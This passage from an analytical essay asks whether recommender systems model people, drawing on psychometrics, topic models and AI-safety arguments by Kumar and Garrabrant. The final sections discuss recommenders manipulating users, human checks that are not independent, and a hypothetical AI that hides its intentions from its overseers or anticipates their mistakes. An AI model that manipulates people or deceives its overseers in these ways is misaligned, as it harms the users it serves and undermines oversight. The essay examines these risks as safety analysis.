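Not all philosophers treat misrepresentation as a separate requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses conditions close to Harding's other two but omits this one, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. I would keep it for recommenders because, unlike an ordinary probe, it can distinguish "is 16" from "watches like a 16-year-old".

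### New situations

Someone who knows you well can often guess how you would react to something new to both of you. A basic matrix factorisation model can't do this for a new video, because the video's vector is random until people have responded to it. Recommenders that also use descriptions of the content can base their predictions on those. Models that compute people's vectors from their histories can also make predictions for new people, as the recommenders in the study by Vassøy and colleagues did.

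User responses are harder to predict for new sequences of items. Ben Ayed and colleagues used a one-step predictor to plan whole sessions that worked on real people, so the predictor must have been informative about sequences the old system wouldn't have chosen. But when Carroll and colleagues used a learned model with artificial users, it was badly wrong about the system that changed users most.

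Both experiments test only the kind of choice the system was trained on. A friend might also predict how you would respond to losing your job or being asked for a loan. A feed ranker outputs probabilities of actions such as likes and replies, so it can't make those predictions, whatever its vectors contain.

### Beliefs and desires

People usually explain an action by both a desire and a belief. Someone takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry and think it will rain. If the belief changes, many actions change at once, including ones nobody has seen this person take before.

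This suggests a test for recommenders. Suppose a person has booked a flight to Rome and then reads that the airline has gone bankrupt. A system that represented the person's beliefs and plans would raise its predictions for train tickets and refund advice, and lower them for airport parking, even if its logs contained no earlier bankruptcy. A system that had learned only which actions tend to follow others would need similar cases in its logs to make the same changes. The test would be difficult to run on a large platform, because its logs contain similar cases for almost everything.

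When researchers look inside recommenders without choosing a trait in advance, they mostly find categories of items and behaviour. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports directions for genres, popularity and trends over time. Kozaczuk and colleagues use more personal-sounding names for patterns, such as "new parent", but they define each pattern as a probability distribution over recorded interactions. They also note that one can merge patterns or split them into finer ones at will. They use "new parent" to describe a way of shopping, without claiming anything about what the parent thinks or wants.

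This is only weak evidence that beliefs are absent. The language model named the directions based on purchases or film titles, so if a direction represented a belief, the model would probably have named it after the associated products.

It is harder to say whether these systems model desires, because a taste for cooking videos is a sort of desire. But the vector doesn't separate what a person values from what merely influences their behaviour, and Gorman and Armstrong show that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

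### A personality test or a topic model?

The best argument that recommenders model humans is that predicting what a particular person will choose is what a human model is for. Psychologists do something very similar. Burr and Cristianini point out that an online action could, under certain assumptions, serve as an item in a psychological test. The main statistical framework for such tests, item response theory, treats each answer as evidence about a hidden trait. For yes-or-no questions and several traits, a standard version is

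P(yes) = σ(θ · a + d)

Here θ is the person's position on the traits, a is how strongly the question depends on each trait, and d is how readily people say yes to it in general. If we replace θ with the user vector, a with the item vector and "yes" with a click, the formula becomes matrix factorisation with an extra number for each item. If we accept a questionnaire score as a crude description of someone's personality, we should accept a user vector as one too, unless we have a reason to treat them differently.

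The vector might be the better description in some respects. Burr and Cristianini suggest that machine learning could find traits that psychology has not named and that group people more effectively than the known ones.

One reason to treat recommender vectors differently from psychological test scores is that psychologists choose questions to measure a particular trait, then check whether the scores measure it. A recommender's data comes from people's responses to whatever items it showed them, and the company mainly checks whether the vectors improve its predictions.

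The best argument that these systems don't model humans also starts from the mathematics. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that when the data are individual purchases, their account of behaviour reduces to latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in documents, with customers in place of documents and products in place of words. Applied to newspapers, the method can learn that "goal" and "referee" go together and predict which other words an article contains, but it contains no model of football or of the journalist. A recommender could likewise succeed because it has an excellent table of which items go together, with each person serving only as a label for a set of items.

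The two sides can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about what counts as a "model". Recommenders learn correlations among human choices and use them to predict what individuals will choose, so it seems fair to say that they model how people choose. The evidence doesn't show that they model how people think or feel, and a system can do well on engagement without doing so.

### What the task requires and what training adds

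Engineers build recommenders to predict people's choices, so modelling those choices, including someone's taste in films, is intended rather than a side effect.

Encoding age and parenthood, by contrast, is a side effect in that it goes beyond the assigned task, but it isn't an accident, because training rewards any information that improves the predictions.

The same trait can be part of the task in one system and a by-product in another. Several large systems take age as an input, so finding age in their vectors is not evidence of a side effect. The clearest measured by-products are age and gender in the MovieLens vectors, because that recommender received no demographic data. Susceptibility to ads is a by-product if a click predictor encodes it, but it is the task when a company trains a model on the purchases an ad caused.

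The evidence that these systems model illness is weaker than the evidence for the other traits people worry about. In Yom-Tov's experiment, the campaign reported questionnaire results suggesting cancer to Google as "purchases", which made illness the target. Being ill changes what people search for and buy, so it is reasonable to infer that a system trained on ordinary engagement would also encode illness, but the experiment did not test this.

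These systems matter for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal because they show that a narrow objective doesn't keep human traits out of a model trained on human behaviour. Predicting a click is a very narrow objective, but a model can improve its predictions by encoding any trait that affects whether a person clicks, and a great many traits do.

For the same reason, we can infer little from recommenders about other kinds of task. How a protein folds doesn't depend on the age of the biologist studying it, so a system that predicts protein structures gains nothing by encoding biologists' ages. In their discussion, Garrabrant and Shah mentioned Go programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as examples of AI that can do well without modelling people, and recommenders are not evidence against that.

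Many tasks are somewhere in between. A system that forecasts passenger numbers for a new tram line would benefit from encoding when people in each district go to work, and perhaps how many of them can afford a car. In such tasks, a system is likely to encode a trait if doing so would improve its predictions and the trait can be inferred from the data. Evidence from recommenders can't show how strong this effect would be for puzzles or physics problems, where humans appear only as the people who set them.

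### Which of the feared dangers apply?

Two of the dangers on Kumar and Garrabrant's list depend on the model being rather like a person. One is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a simulated being that can suffer. The other is that a system built to predict people might develop parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only a little to this risk. There is little reason to expect either danger from a vector that records tastes and helps produce click probabilities.

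Their worry about bugs applies much more directly. Their toy example is a system whose objective has the wrong sign. In the earlier example of X's scoring formula, a post scored 0.05. With the same made-up weights, a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report scores −0.48. If a bug reversed the sign, the second post would rank higher, with 0.48 against −0.05, and the feed would fill with whatever each person was most likely to report. Without information about people, the same bug would produce only a random feed. Engineers would probably notice a mistake this large within hours, but a smaller one could last much longer.

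Human checks on recommenders also lack independence in the way Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Meta, for example, ranked Reels partly by predicted survey ratings and then counted higher ratings as evidence of improvement. The ratings may well have risen because the videos were better, but videos that merely prompt high ratings would have passed the same check, like the bad transit designs that look good. A more independent check would measure something the system wasn't trained to predict, such as what people choose from a fixed menu outside the app.

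Manipulation is the most serious of these dangers, and a recommender can manipulate people without a model of the mind. In the ten-round example, the system needed only a rough idea of who was susceptible. Burr and Cristianini describe four uses of inferred traits: diagnosis, prediction, persuasion and control. The first two require only observing people, while the other two also require acting on them. Recommenders already do both, since they record what a person does and choose what the person sees next. Ben Ayed and colleagues changed a predictor's objective and added a search, which turned it into a system that planned whole sessions. They did this without collecting any new kind of information about people. This supports the claim that a system that models people needs few design changes to manipulate them.

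A model can also do harm because it is crude. Burr and Cristianini warn that when a system tries to control someone's mental state, small errors in its estimate of that state can lead to large swings, especially if the system's actions affect what it observes. They compare this to reversing a trailer, where a slight misjudgement of the angle quickly grows.

Still, these models are too limited for the most alarming kinds of manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant also consider an AI that hides its intentions or breaks into secure systems by anticipating its overseers' mistakes. An ordinary recommender chooses among items that other people made, and its training data describe viewers and shoppers, with little or nothing about how its engineers inspect it.

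By 2021 Garrabrant had a more precise idea of what "close" meant. An overseer might be able to tell whether an AI is reasoning about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether an AI reasoning about people is serving or manipulating them. Recommenders have this problem. The same vectors and arithmetic could lead one person to opera and another to provocative videos they later regret watching, so an engineer inspecting the vectors would have trouble telling the two cases apart without also measuring what happened to the people.
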